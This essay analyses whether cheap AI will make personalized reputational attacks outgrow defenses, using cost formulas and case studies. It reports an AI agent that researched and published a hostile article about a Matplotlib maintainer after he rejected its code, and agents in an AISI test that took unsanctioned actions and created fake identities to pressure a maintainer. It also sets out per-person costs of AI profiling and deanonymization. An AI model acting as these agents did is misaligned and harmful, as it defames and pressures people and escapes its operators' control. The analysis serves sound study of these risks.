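# The falling cost of personalized reputational attacks, and whether attacks will outgrow defenses

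## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

A reputational attack is material that someone publishes, or sends privately, to make other people think worse of a named person. The material can be false, misleading, or true but picked so selectively that it misleads. Rumors, anonymous letters and hostile newspaper stories all fit this definition, and all are much older than computers. The labor is now cheaper because a language model, the kind of AI system that reads and writes text, can look up a stranger, draft an accusation around whatever it finds and, if connected to a blog or a social media account, post the result. According to the scaling argument, this lower price will make attacks grow in number and in personal detail faster than anyone can defend against them.

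Writing text is only one of the steps that lead to harm. Suppose a former business partner wants to hurt an accountant. The partner first does target research to find something to use, such as an old quarrel with a client over a refund. The next step is production, which means writing the quarrel up as theft, perhaps with a fake recording attached. Delivery then puts the result where someone could see it, such as a website, an inbox or a paid advertisement. The accountant is harmed only if someone reads it, believes it enough to act on it, and takes away a client, a job or a friendship.

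The harm from an attack depends on who reads it. A wide audience comes across the page by chance, while a decision-maker, such as an employer, a bank or an AI system that screens applicants, looks the target up before making a decision that affects them. One decision-maker can do more harm than ten thousand casual readers, so page views are a poor measure of harm.

The word "personalized" is also ambiguous. An attacker can tailor an attack to the target, by using facts about the accountant, or to the audience, by adapting it to its readers' traits. Much of the evidence on cheap personalization comes from spear phishing, which tricks people with emails built from facts about them. In spear phishing, the target is also the only reader the email needs. A reputational attack is aimed at other readers, and the accountant's hobbies may mean nothing to the accountant's clients. Spear phishing results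 are therefore good evidence about the cost of researching and writing a reputational attack, but poor evidence about the stages that follow.

### The old trade-off between many victims and one

Attackers used to have to choose between hitting many people crudely and hitting one person carefully. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper on the economics of computer crime, distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted attacks, which take effort for every victim. Scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people, so a targeted attacker can make up the difference only by choosing victims whose value is well above average.

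*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) defines an attack as scalable when C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, so that doubling the number of victims adds little to the cost. The cost of all other attacks rises in proportion to N, and attacks that use knowledge of the target are usually of this kind. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the names are worth.

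Herley adds the cost of finding victims worth attacking. If one person in 10,000 would yield a profit and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the profitable people as among the rest. Somebody who extorts strangers for a living has to do this search, but a partner with a grudge doesn't, having already chosen the victim.

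The modern restatement comes from Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They wrote that an attacker "can either go deep, or go wide, but not both", and that the human effort required is why the average person has had little to fear from well-resourced attackers targeting them personally. They argued that language models remove this trade-off, and tested them on the Enron archive, half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company. Without human help, a model found secrets that could be used for blackmail, including an executive's affair with another employee. For the simpler job of finding passwords and card numbers, the cheapest models cost $60 to $100 for the whole archive, or well under a dollar per employee. Conventional software cost $1.50 but found about half as many passwords. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged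 that some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely, but expected falling prices to change that.

### The argument, premise by premise

The idea that AI would loosen this trade-off is older than the models that did it. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set it out after a workshop in Oxford, at a time when they knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI. Cheaper labor, they reasoned, lets more people carry out a given attack, lets each of them do it more often, and makes it worthwhile to go after victims who were previously not worth the trouble. The trade-off between scale and effectiveness becomes "less acute". Applied to reputations, the argument runs like this:

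1. Each stage that takes an attacker's labor (target research, production, delivery) gets cheaper. This is a premise about prices.
2. When attacks get cheaper, attackers attempt more of them and tailor each one more closely to its target. This is a premise about behavior.
3. Defenses depend on human work that is slower or costlier than the attacker's. This is a premise about defense.
4. Therefore the harm that nobody repairs grows.

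The first premise has the best evidence, at least for production. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a cost of $0.002 to $0.004 for an email personalized from the victim's public social media posts, using models that were already old when the study appeared. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates that a social media propaganda post costs about $0.44 when written by hand and about $0.01 when written by a model. The saving is nearly 98% without human review, but Musser expected most operators to have a person check the output before posting it, and that person's wages would reduce the saving to at most about 70%. An AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out many steps by itself with tools such as a browser or a blog, can work without that person. Musser also warned that writing may cost little compared with maintaining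 a stock of fake accounts and finding channels for the material. Musser cites skeptics who similarly argued that making content cheaper changes little if it already costs next to nothing.

The second premise is harder to establish, because it is about what people want. Herley's attacker wants money, and attacks only when the average gain exceeds the cost. For such a person cost is the "principal brake" on effort, so lowering it should produce more attacks. Someone with a grudge is different. The accountant's former partner could always have written a nasty post in an evening, for free, and cheap text adds little to that. It does make possible a careful post backed by weeks' worth of digging, and the same treatment of fifty other people, though few people with a grudge have that many targets. Brundage and colleagues gave a second reason to expect more attempts, unrelated to cost. Automation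 puts distance between attackers and their victims and makes attackers harder to identify, and both may make people more willing to attack. They offered this as plausible, by analogy with drone operators, and had no measurements of it.

Brundage and colleagues made the third premise a condition of their forecast, which holds "absent the development of adequate defenses". They pointed out that the properties that make attacks scalable also make defenses scalable, with the spam filter as the standard example. But they expected people to be much harder to protect from manipulation than computers are from intrusion. Musser's results give some support to this pessimistic view. Monitoring by an AI company adds little to the costs of a propagandist who can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without being monitored by its developer.

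A mathematical argument also challenges the third premise, or at least the intuition behind it. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models an intruder who must get past several independent layers of defense. If each of n layers fails with probability q, a single attempt succeeds with probability qⁿ, and it takes roughly L/qⁿ attempts to produce a small overall risk L of at least one breach. That number grows exponentially with n. If each layer fails half the time, ten more layers cancel a thousandfold increase in attempts. Attacks can therefore grow much faster than defenses without raising the risk of a breach.

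This may not help the accountant much. Lohn writes about computer networks, whose owners can buy another layer of defense. An attack on a reputation also has to pass filters, since a platform may block it, people may scroll past it, and readers may not believe it. But the accountant doesn't own any of these filters and can't add more.

### A formula for harm

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. They establish that people attempt more attacks and that defenders struggle to keep up. They don't establish that anyone reads the additional attacks or believes them. Writing the chain of events as a product makes the gap visible:

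H = N · p · R · b · h

| Term | Meaning | What acts on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| N | attempted attacks in a given period | cheapness |
| p | share of attempts delivered | platform friction |
| R | readers per delivered attack (its reach) | limits on attention |
| b | share of readers who believe it | credibility |
| h | harm per believing reader | who the reader is |

Platform friction is anything a platform does to make posting harder or slower, such as identity checks, rate limits, removal and reduced ranking. The attention limit is the limited time audiences have, so more material doesn't necessarily lead to more reading. In R, readers include both people who look at a page and AI systems that retrieve it.

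Of the five terms, lower costs directly affect only N, but they can affect the others indirectly. Cheaper research may turn up a detail that makes an accusation more believable, which raises b, and a rapid supply of new accounts may weaken a platform's checks, which raises p. Each of these effects needs its own evidence beyond a low price per message. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) makes a similar distinction about foreign influence campaigns: generative AI can increase their quantity and quality, but whether they change public opinion remains an open question. The common argument that fears of AI misinformation are overblown is mostly a claim that R stays small.

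A hypothetical example shows how attempts can grow much faster than harm. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, half are delivered, each delivered attack reaches 40 readers, and a tenth of those readers believe it. That makes 2,000 believing readers. Attempts then rise tenfold, and platforms respond by blocking three quarters of them. Because the audience hasn't grown, each delivered attack now reaches only 10 readers. The result is 2,500 believing readers, a quarter more than before. If the share delivered and the number of readers per attack had stayed the same, the tenfold rise would have produced 20,000 believing readers, and the scaling argument would be right.

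Since the terms multiply, their growth rates (strictly, the rates of change of their logarithms) add up, so harm grows whenever N grows faster than the product of the other four terms shrinks. R is an average over all delivered attacks, and the new attacks may not resemble the old ones. When an attack took a week of work, people presumably saved the effort for targets whom others had some interest in reading about. The attacks that only became worthwhile at a cent apiece probably have fewer readers. They can still be harmful, because h can be very large when the only reader is deciding whether to hire the target.

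Defenses are counted through their effects on the other variables rather than through a separate variable. A platform lowers p by blocking a post and lowers R by taking one down after a day. A convincing rebuttal lowers b, and a court award of damages offsets some of h. H is therefore the harm that remains after defenses have acted, which is the quantity in the argument's conclusion.

### Three sources of attacks

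Attempted attacks can come from a person using AI, an organization that sells attacks as a service, or a misaligned agent, meaning an AI agent whose goals or methods its developer and operator did not intend. A falling price affects each differently.

The scaling argument most naturally fits the case of a person using AI. *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Dupré, 2026) describes accounts on the social network X that alter real photographs of celebrities to show them drinking while pregnant or cheating on a partner, apparently to earn X's payouts for popular posts. One account showed the same singer as alarmingly thin on November 2 and several sizes larger a week later. Money and cheap images have produced many posts about famous people with a ready audience, but with hardly any research into the targets and very little tailoring.

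Organizations have sold reputational attacks without needing AI. In *Information wars*, Dinneen (2026) exchanged emails with a website operator who was happy to take money from oligarchs and "crypto gambling crooks" to publish stories. Dinneen also recounts a separate case in which a financier sued an online newspaper, the London Post, over a damaging story and won more than £220,000 in damages and costs after the paper failed to appear in court. A seller that owns several websites has already paid for a place to publish attacks and can spread that cost over many customers. Using AI to write the stories lowers the seller's wage bill, but it isn't obvious that wages were keeping customers away.

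The number of attacks by misaligned agents depends less on price than on how many agents are running and how often one goes wrong, because nobody buys these attacks. Brundage and colleagues deliberately excluded this source, considering only individuals and organizations that use AI, or compromise an AI system, to undermine someone's security. In the best-known possible case, in February 2026, an AI agent published a hostile article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, who had rejected its code. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that its operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing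 the prompt. Shambaugh thinks the distinction matters little to victims, since personalized defamation is now "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective" either way. But it matters a good deal for a forecast, because laws and penalties can deter a malicious operator, whereas a careless operator's agent calls for better engineering and supervision.

### What would count against the argument

The argument is about rates, so one spectacular attack can't confirm it and one flop can't refute it.

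The price premise would fail if the full cost of a delivered attack stayed level. That could happen even with free text if platforms made usable accounts so scarce that higher delivery costs cancelled the savings. The behavior premise would fail if costs fell tenfold and the yearly number of attempts barely changed, or rose only because of crude attacks like the celebrity photographs. Herley argues that if an attack cost nothing, attackers would hit every target all the time, and the puzzle would be why there is so little spam. Most people who search for their own name find no attack, although a personalized message costs less than a cent to write. Either some other cost still deters attackers, or few people want to attack.

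The defense premise would be false if the time and money a victim needs to get an attack removed or corrected fell as fast as the attacker's costs. All three premises could be true and the conclusion still false if p, R or b shrank as fast as N grew.

The argument depends on N more than on any of the other four terms, and N is one of the hardest to observe. Public logs of AI incidents exist, and the AI Incident Database lists the Matplotlib case as number 1373, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). But these logs contain only the attacks that somebody noticed, connected with AI and reported, so an email to the accountant's biggest client will never appear in them. Their counts may also rise because the press has become more interested, or stay flat because people have tired of reporting attacks. A more informative method would be to draw a fixed sample of ordinary people and check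 every few months which attacks on them exist, how many readers those attacks have had and how long they stayed up. A survey of employers could catch some of the private attacks. If attempts in such a sample rose severalfold while the damage to the people in it stayed flat, the scaling argument would be wrong, however little the attacks cost.

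## Working through one documented attack

Nobody can yet count reputational attacks reliably, but one well-recorded attack can show what each stage costs. The Matplotlib case is unusually well recorded because the agent did most of its work on GitHub, a code-sharing website where anyone can see what an account did and when. The target then collected and published those records.

### From a rejected change to a hostile article

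People download Matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and volunteers like Scott Shambaugh decide which outside changes go into it. By early 2026 they were receiving so many poor submissions from AI tools that the project required a human who understood the code to vouch for every change. Then agents began submitting changes with no apparent human involvement. The Shamblog connects their arrival with OpenClaw, free software released about two weeks earlier. Its users give an AI agent a personality, let it run freely on their own computers and often come back a week later to see what it has done.

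On the night of February 10, one of these agents, called MJ Rathbun, offered Matplotlib a small change that made one operation 36% faster by the agent's own measurement. Shambaugh had already found this improvement and written it up as an exercise for new programmers, which took him longer than making the change would have. He closed the agent's request, explaining that the task was for human contributors.

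In its own published log, *Two Hours of War*, the agent described going from submitting the code to a "full-on public battle" in two hours (Rathbun, 2026). It searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub, found at least seven of his speed improvements that the project had accepted, and picked out one that had gained only 25%. It wrote a 1,100-word article around this example, accusing him by name of hypocrisy, prejudice and insecurity. The article also used personal information from elsewhere on the web and some details that the model had made up. The comparison of 25% with 36% may well have been accurate, but it misled readers by leaving out the reason for the rejection. The agent put the article on its blog, posted a link under the closed request, and listed monitoring whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" as a next step.

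Shambaugh found the link when he woke up. He replied in the same thread, explaining the policy and calling the article a wholly inappropriate response to a rejected change. The agent apologized there and in a new blog post, but left the attack online. The Shamblog's reconstruction of GitHub's records shows the account working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The account published the attack 8 hours into that period.

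The agent continued to offer code to other projects. Its operator kept it running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment", but never explained why the agent had been kept running. The account became inactive after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

### What each stage cost

In an interview for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh estimated that the attack took one or two of the agent's 59 hours. That time covers target research, production and delivery, none of which took any human work if the operator's account is true. The operator told The Shamblog that their replies to the agent were usually five or ten words long, such as "respond how you want", and that nobody reviewed the article before it was published. When the agent reported that people were reacting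 badly, the operator replied only "you should act more professional".

The operator had done most of the work earlier, setting up a virtual machine, separate accounts, a schedule of reminders and a blog. The blog was meant to be a convenient way to read what the agent was doing, but the attack was published there. All of this had been set up for writing scientific software, so the attack took almost no extra effort. Someone who set out to attack people would have to do the same setup for that purpose, but could reuse it for any number of targets.

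No one has published what the computing cost. The operator switched between models from several companies, and a reader commenting on The Shamblog guessed that the agent was using "hundreds of dollars" worth of model time. If the 59 hours cost $300, spread evenly, the attack's share would be $5 to $10. That is hundreds of times the one cent that Musser estimated for a machine-written propaganda post, but it covers research and posting as well as writing.

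The agent encountered hardly any platform barriers when it delivered the attack. The three obstacles in its log were all minor technical problems, such as a wrong link that it deleted and reposted.

Shambaugh spent hours the same day writing a public reply. Over the following days he wrote three more long posts, talked to several reporters, and extended a volunteer's spreadsheet into a full record of the agent's activity. Not all of this work was necessary to defend himself. He told Weiss that he kept pushing the story because he thought people weren't ready for what such agents could do, and a target who only wanted to correct the record could have stopped after the first day. Even so, an expert's working day is far more effort than a few short messages.

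### What the article achieved

The attack didn't get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth accepting from anyone.

The attack did better with readers. Shambaugh estimated in The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet sided with the agent. This is the case's closest thing to a measurement of b, the share of readers who believe an attack, but it is rough. He counted only the comments he happened to come across, and people who comment may not think like people who only read. Commenters could also side with the agent without believing the attack. Some wanted to know why he hadn't simply merged good code, which is a fair question even from someone who doesn't think him a bigot. At least one comment under his own posts came from a self-described OpenClaw agent.

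Support for the agent generally appeared where people had linked directly to its article, and less where they had linked to Shambaugh's account or to the full GitHub thread. So the attack worked best on people who saw only the article, as someone looking up a stranger's name may well do. Shambaugh said in WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* (2026) that the article was on the first page of Google results for his name a day after the attack. He worried that a future employer's AI system would find it there and advise against hiring him. The article may have ranked that high partly because he and others were already pointing people to it.

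On February 13 the technology news site Ars Technica ran a story about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. His blog blocks AI systems from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up plausible quotations because it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this "a serious failure of our standards". The site took the story down after two days and later fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

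Within three days, two AI systems had put false material about Shambaugh in public, the second time through Ars Technica, a trusted publication. Nobody at Ars Technica meant him any harm, and the invented remarks were close to his real opinions, but some readers took the retraction to mean that the attack itself was in doubt. Shambaugh still counted the episode as an example of accountability working, because Ars Technica had a reputation to lose and a named person took responsibility, neither of which was true of the agent's blog.

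Lasting damage is hard to find. Shambaugh told Weiss that the article hadn't bothered him personally and that he was more excited about volunteering than before. He also didn't consider it libelous, saying that the false parts weren't seriously defaming and that some of the defaming parts were technically true.

### An unusual target and a clumsy attacker

Shambaugh described himself as "a uniquely well-prepared first target". He had removed his personal information from data brokers, the companies that collect and sell it, and had long been careful about what he posted under his real name, so the agent's search found little to use beyond his coding record. He had also experimented with AI agents, and he recognized this one as a machine and never feared that an obsessive stranger was after him. He told Weiss that he "totally got lucky", partly because the agent's website identified it as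 an AI.

His publicity makes the case even less typical than his preparation does. The agent had posted its article on an obscure blog and in one thread about code, and most readers probably found it because Shambaugh's reply went viral. He risked that wider exposure deliberately, hoping to "smother the reputational poisoning with the truth". A target without an audience has worse options. Staying quiet limits the number of readers but leaves the attack unanswered for anyone who searches the target's name. It also keeps the attack out of the public record, so the known cases lean towards people who can attract an audience.

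Jack Yan described a less lucky case in a comment on The Shamblog. He wrote that for nine months of 2024 people used AI programs to publish false blog posts about him, at least one a day and hundreds in all. He found Medium and YouTube helpful and LinkedIn "hopeless", and about 1% of the individual blogs he contacted admitted the mistake and removed the post. He called the hours he spent on it "astronomical". This is one man's uncorroborated account, but it describes a burden that Shambaugh never had to bear.

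The attacker was also unrepresentative, which made the case milder than it might have been. Shambaugh called it a "baby" case and "pretty sloppy". The agent attacked where its target was sure to notice at once, and then apologized. A person who wanted to ruin someone would more likely hide the source and write to people the target never hears from. This case is probably a better guide to such a person's costs than to the effects of their attack.

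### Who decided to attack

The Shamblog lists evidence for each of Shambaugh's three possibilities: an agent acting alone (75%), an attack that the operator directed or approved (20%), and a human posing as an AI (5%).

The last possibility, that a person was posing as a bot, is the least likely. A person would struggle to work at regular intervals for 59 hours, or to research and write two long posts as fast as this account did. The possibility does have some support, since nobody had seen an attack of this type before, and an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

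As evidence that the agent acted alone, Shambaugh cites its behavior afterwards. It apologized and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit someone trolling for attention, and the article stayed up after the apology, as if nobody was monitoring the blog. The operator's own statement also reads quite unlike the agent's posts, with spelling mistakes, a wandering style and a different apostrophe character.

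The agent's configuration file, its "soul document", also makes the attack less surprising. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down when it was right, but also not to be an asshole. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. Shambaugh split his 75% between two explanations for the file's contents. Either the operator wrote it to be combative, or the agent, which could edit the file, gradually made it combative by itself. The operator claimed not to know when the line about not backing down had appeared. Shambaugh's best guess was a mixture of the two.

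The case that a person directed the attack rests mostly on how little anyone can check. The operator is anonymous, apologized half-heartedly, could have invented the soul document, and was able to message the agent throughout the 59 hours. The only public logs are of the agent's activity on GitHub. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral, though Shambaugh suspected opportunists with no connection to the agent. A reader of his blog thought the article's tone was too different from that of the agent's other posts, and suspected a human was role-playing through the agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), writing on February 12, judged the agent "autonomous enough" to have answered the rejection with a blog post, but he was relying on the same public evidence as everyone else.

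Most of the evidence for autonomy shows that a machine wrote the attack, but it is much weaker on whether a human ordered it. An operator could have given the order in one sentence in the eighth hour without changing the activity record, the writing style or even the apostrophes. The case for putting autonomy at 75% and a human order at 20% rests mainly on the operator's word, the apology and the lack of further attacks, so odds of nearly four to one seem a little generous. The cost estimate holds either way, since ordering the attack would have taken only one more short message.

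### The forecast, and two later cases

In his first post, written within a day or so of the attack, Shambaugh called it "ineffectual" but thought the same attack would work today "against the right person". He predicted that after one or two more generations, such attacks "will be a serious threat" to the social order. The forecast is firmly worded but would be hard to prove wrong, because he gave no date and didn't say whether a generation meant a new model or new agent software, or how anyone could recognize a threat to the social order. In his next post, he called the attack "effective" because of the comments siding with the agent.

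By March he sounded less certain. He told Weiss that it was a race between existing institutions breaking and people finding new ways of working, and "I'm not sure which it's going to be". He said that laws against libel and extortion assume that one bad actor has a handful of targets, and he expected that number to climb.

Two other incidents help show whether the Matplotlib agent was unusual. In the first, milder one, 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent called Tom, which wrote several blog posts complaining that the Wikipedia editors who banned it had "interrogated" it about "whether I was real enough" to have chosen its own topics. The setting is almost the same as in the Matplotlib case, with volunteers enforcing a rule and an agent that has its own blog. But Tom complained about how the editors treated it, with no sign of research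 into anyone's past, so an agent that blogs about a rejection doesn't necessarily produce a personalized attack.

The second is more serious. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a routine evaluation of AI agents' hacking ability. It had given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The agents targeted real people and organizations. Willison quotes the technical report's count of 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers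 in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirmed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions in the test. Here too, an agent pressured a volunteer whose approval it needed to get its code accepted. Because it used fake supporters rather than a smear, the case is evidence about agents' willingness to pressure people and their ability to create accounts to do so. It provides little evidence about attacks on reputation.

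The AISI incident does help with the question the Matplotlib case left open, because AISI ran the test itself and didn't have to rely on an anonymous operator's word. In early August, though, its researchers were still unsure how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic said at the end of August that it was analyzing the incident in depth, and in October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

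The agents' unauthorized activity began on July 25, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. The institute has since searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behavior and is adding real-time monitoring to future evaluations.

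## Estimating the cost of research and production

The Matplotlib agent's target was unusually careful, so experiments on larger groups of people give a better idea of what a search for facts about someone usually finds and what it costs. Both depend heavily on what the attacker starts with, which may be only a name, a suspicion that the target posts under a pseudonym, or a pile of private documents.

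### Starting from a name

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts with a person's full name and main affiliation, searches the web, and keeps a running file of facts. The team tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent collected an average of 96 facts per person, and the team found 93% of them correct. Human experts found 15 facts per person, all correct, in about 18 minutes. The agent took 21 minutes, but it needed no human attention and cost less than $3.

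The actual cost may be well below that. The agent used about 565,000 tokens per person (tokens are the word fragments that providers bill for), and Chen and colleagues assumed prices of $0.626 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. At those prices, the bill would have been $2.83 if the agent had written all the tokens and 35 cents if it had only read them. An agent that searches the web reads much more than it writes, so the model probably cost closer to 35 cents per person, though a commercial search service could add to that.

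A second trial used 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who each checked their own file. The agent, now running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. For one volunteer, it combined location tags from posts about cafes and restaurants to infer a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, none of which appeared on any single page.

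These numbers overstate what an attacker gets. About half of the main participants were scholars, who leave an unusually long public trail, and Chen and colleagues treat their results as a likely upper bound. The most common facts were accomplishments and traces of online activity, such as prizes and profile pages, which give an attacker little to accuse someone of. The experiment measured the number and sensitivity of the facts, but not whether they would make anyone think worse of the person. Harmless facts can still be of some use to an attacker. The Matplotlib agent, for example, cited accepted code to accuse its target of hypocrisy. Such facts can also make a false story sound as if someone who knows the target wrote it.

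### Finding what people wrote under another name

People are more likely to write something embarrassing under a pseudonym. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could identify the people behind 338 accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. All 338 had linked to their LinkedIn profile, so the researchers knew the right answers. A model summarized each person's posts and removed names, handles and links. An agent with web search then tried to identify the person. It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess at the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, for work that the researchers think could take a dedicated human investigator hours.

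People who link an account to their own CV aren't trying to hide, and they probably reveal more in their posts than people who are. Lermen and colleagues say these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The agent did less well in their other tests. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it identified 25% to 52% of people, and 72% to 90% of its guesses were right. It also tried to identify 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It appears to have identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, even though all 33 had discussed their past research, which is a strong clue.

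An attacker usually has the opposite problem, since they know the name and want to find the hidden account. Lermen and colleagues tested this too, by matching 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When tuned so that 99% of its matches were right, their method found 45% of the accounts. An older statistical technique found 0.1%. The people in this test had also linked their accounts themselves, so the same caution applies.

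The method works much better on people who have written more. In a test on Reddit film forums, it tried to match two halves of a person's activity using only the films they discussed. It matched 3% of people when the halves had one film in common and 48% when they had ten or more, with 90% of its matches correct in both cases. People who have never posted under a pseudonym have no pseudonymous accounts for it to find.

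An attacker often can't know in advance whether there is anything to find, and this makes mistakes more common. Let π be the share of targets who have a hidden account. Among those who do, let TPR be the share matched to the right account and FMR the share matched to a wrong one. Among those who don't, let FPIR be the share matched to some stranger's account anyway. The share of matches that are correct is then

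precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Suppose a search finds the hidden accounts of 50% of the targets who have one, and wrongly matches 5% of targets to a stranger's account, whether or not they have a hidden account. If every target has a hidden account, 91% of the matches are right. If only one target in ten has one, half of the matches attribute a stranger's posts to the target. A careful investigator can demand stronger evidence and accept fewer matches. In one of the Reddit tests, Lermen and colleagues estimated that a strict threshold would still find about 9% of the real matches at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 had a real match. A careless attacker can skip that step and publish the stranger's posts as the target's.

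Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) got similar results with different data in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They gave a web-searching agent 40 search histories from the logs that AOL released without names in 2006, choosing histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. Using public evidence, the researchers confirmed ten of the agent's identifications. Identifying the person behind a history also links them to any searches it contains about illness, debt or a family crisis. In a separate benchmark, an agent running on Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases, even though its instructions framed the task as ordinary analysis. This matters for the risk from misaligned agents, which could find damaging information about a person while doing an unrelated job.

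### Reading private archives

The most damaging material is often private. Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the models they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could reliably spot the affair in the Enron emails, and that searching the whole archive with it would cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 for each of the 150 employees, far more than a search for passwords. They had some basis for forecasting that prices would fall, since a small model already found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price. Recordings were cheaper to search than email, and for $15 or less, a model searched 680 recorded Enron calls and meetings and found three discussions that clearly incriminated the company.

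An attacker can only search an archive they have. Carlini and colleagues assume a criminal who has broken into the victim's computer, which would be hard for most people with a grudge. But the accountant's former business partner may already have ten years of shared correspondence and not need to break in. Former partners, spouses and employees are among the people most likely to have both a grudge and an archive, but they used to lack the patience to read it all.

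Researching a person used to take hours of skilled work and now costs a few dollars. Targeted attacks are still not quite scalable in Herley's sense, because researching twice as many people costs twice as much. At $3 per person, an attacker can research one enemy for almost nothing and fifty for $150. Researching a million people would cost $3 million, so attackers working at that scale still have to be selective.

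### Where the money goes in writing

Musser's 2023 model of propaganda costs is still a clear way to see how much automated writing saves, although its prices are out of date. If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w/L. Musser took both figures from press reports about Russian troll farms, which paid between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and expected about 5 to 25 posts an hour. The cost per post therefore ranges from $0.06 to $1.91, with an average of $0.44.

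Now a model writes the drafts and the same worker reviews them. The worker gets through drafts α times as fast as they could write posts, which makes αL drafts an hour. Each draft costs w/αL in wages plus IC, the inference cost, which is the price of running the model once. Only a share p of the drafts is good enough to use, so a usable post takes 1/p drafts on average. (This p is not the p in the formula for harm, which stands for the share of attacks delivered.) Reviewing is cheaper than writing when

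(w/αL + IC) / p < w/L

The model costs so little compared with the worker that IC is almost negligible, so using the model saves money when roughly α > 1/p. Someone who reviews five times as fast as they write (α = 5) can discard almost four out of five drafts and still break even. Musser had little evidence about α and let it vary between 2 and 10. On average, using the model saved money when at least a quarter of its drafts were usable.

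If α = 5, p = 0.75 and IC = $0.01, each draft costs $0.44/5 = $0.088 in wages and $0.01 for the model, for a total of $0.098. Dividing by 0.75 gives about $0.13 per usable post, a saving of 70%.

Model prices have fallen a long way since then. GPT-4, the most expensive model Musser considered, cost $60 per million tokens. Chen and colleagues used a price of $5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is no longer a leading model. At $5, a 40-token post costs 0.02 cents. The table shows that the lower price makes little difference while a person still reviews everything.

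| Way of producing a post | Wages per usable post | Model cost per usable post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person writes | 44¢ | none | 44¢ |
| Model drafts, person reviews, IC = 1¢ | 11.7¢ | 1.3¢ | 13.1¢ |
| Model drafts, person reviews, IC = 0.02¢ | 11.7¢ | 0.03¢ | 11.8¢ |
| Model drafts, nobody reviews, IC = 0.02¢ | none | 0.03¢ | 0.03¢ |

Switching to the cheaper model saves a supervised operation little more than a cent per post, while removing the reviewer saves nearly twelve cents. Even if every draft were usable, the reviewer's wages would come to 8.8 cents per post, so improving the model's writing cannot bring the cost near zero while someone has to read each post.

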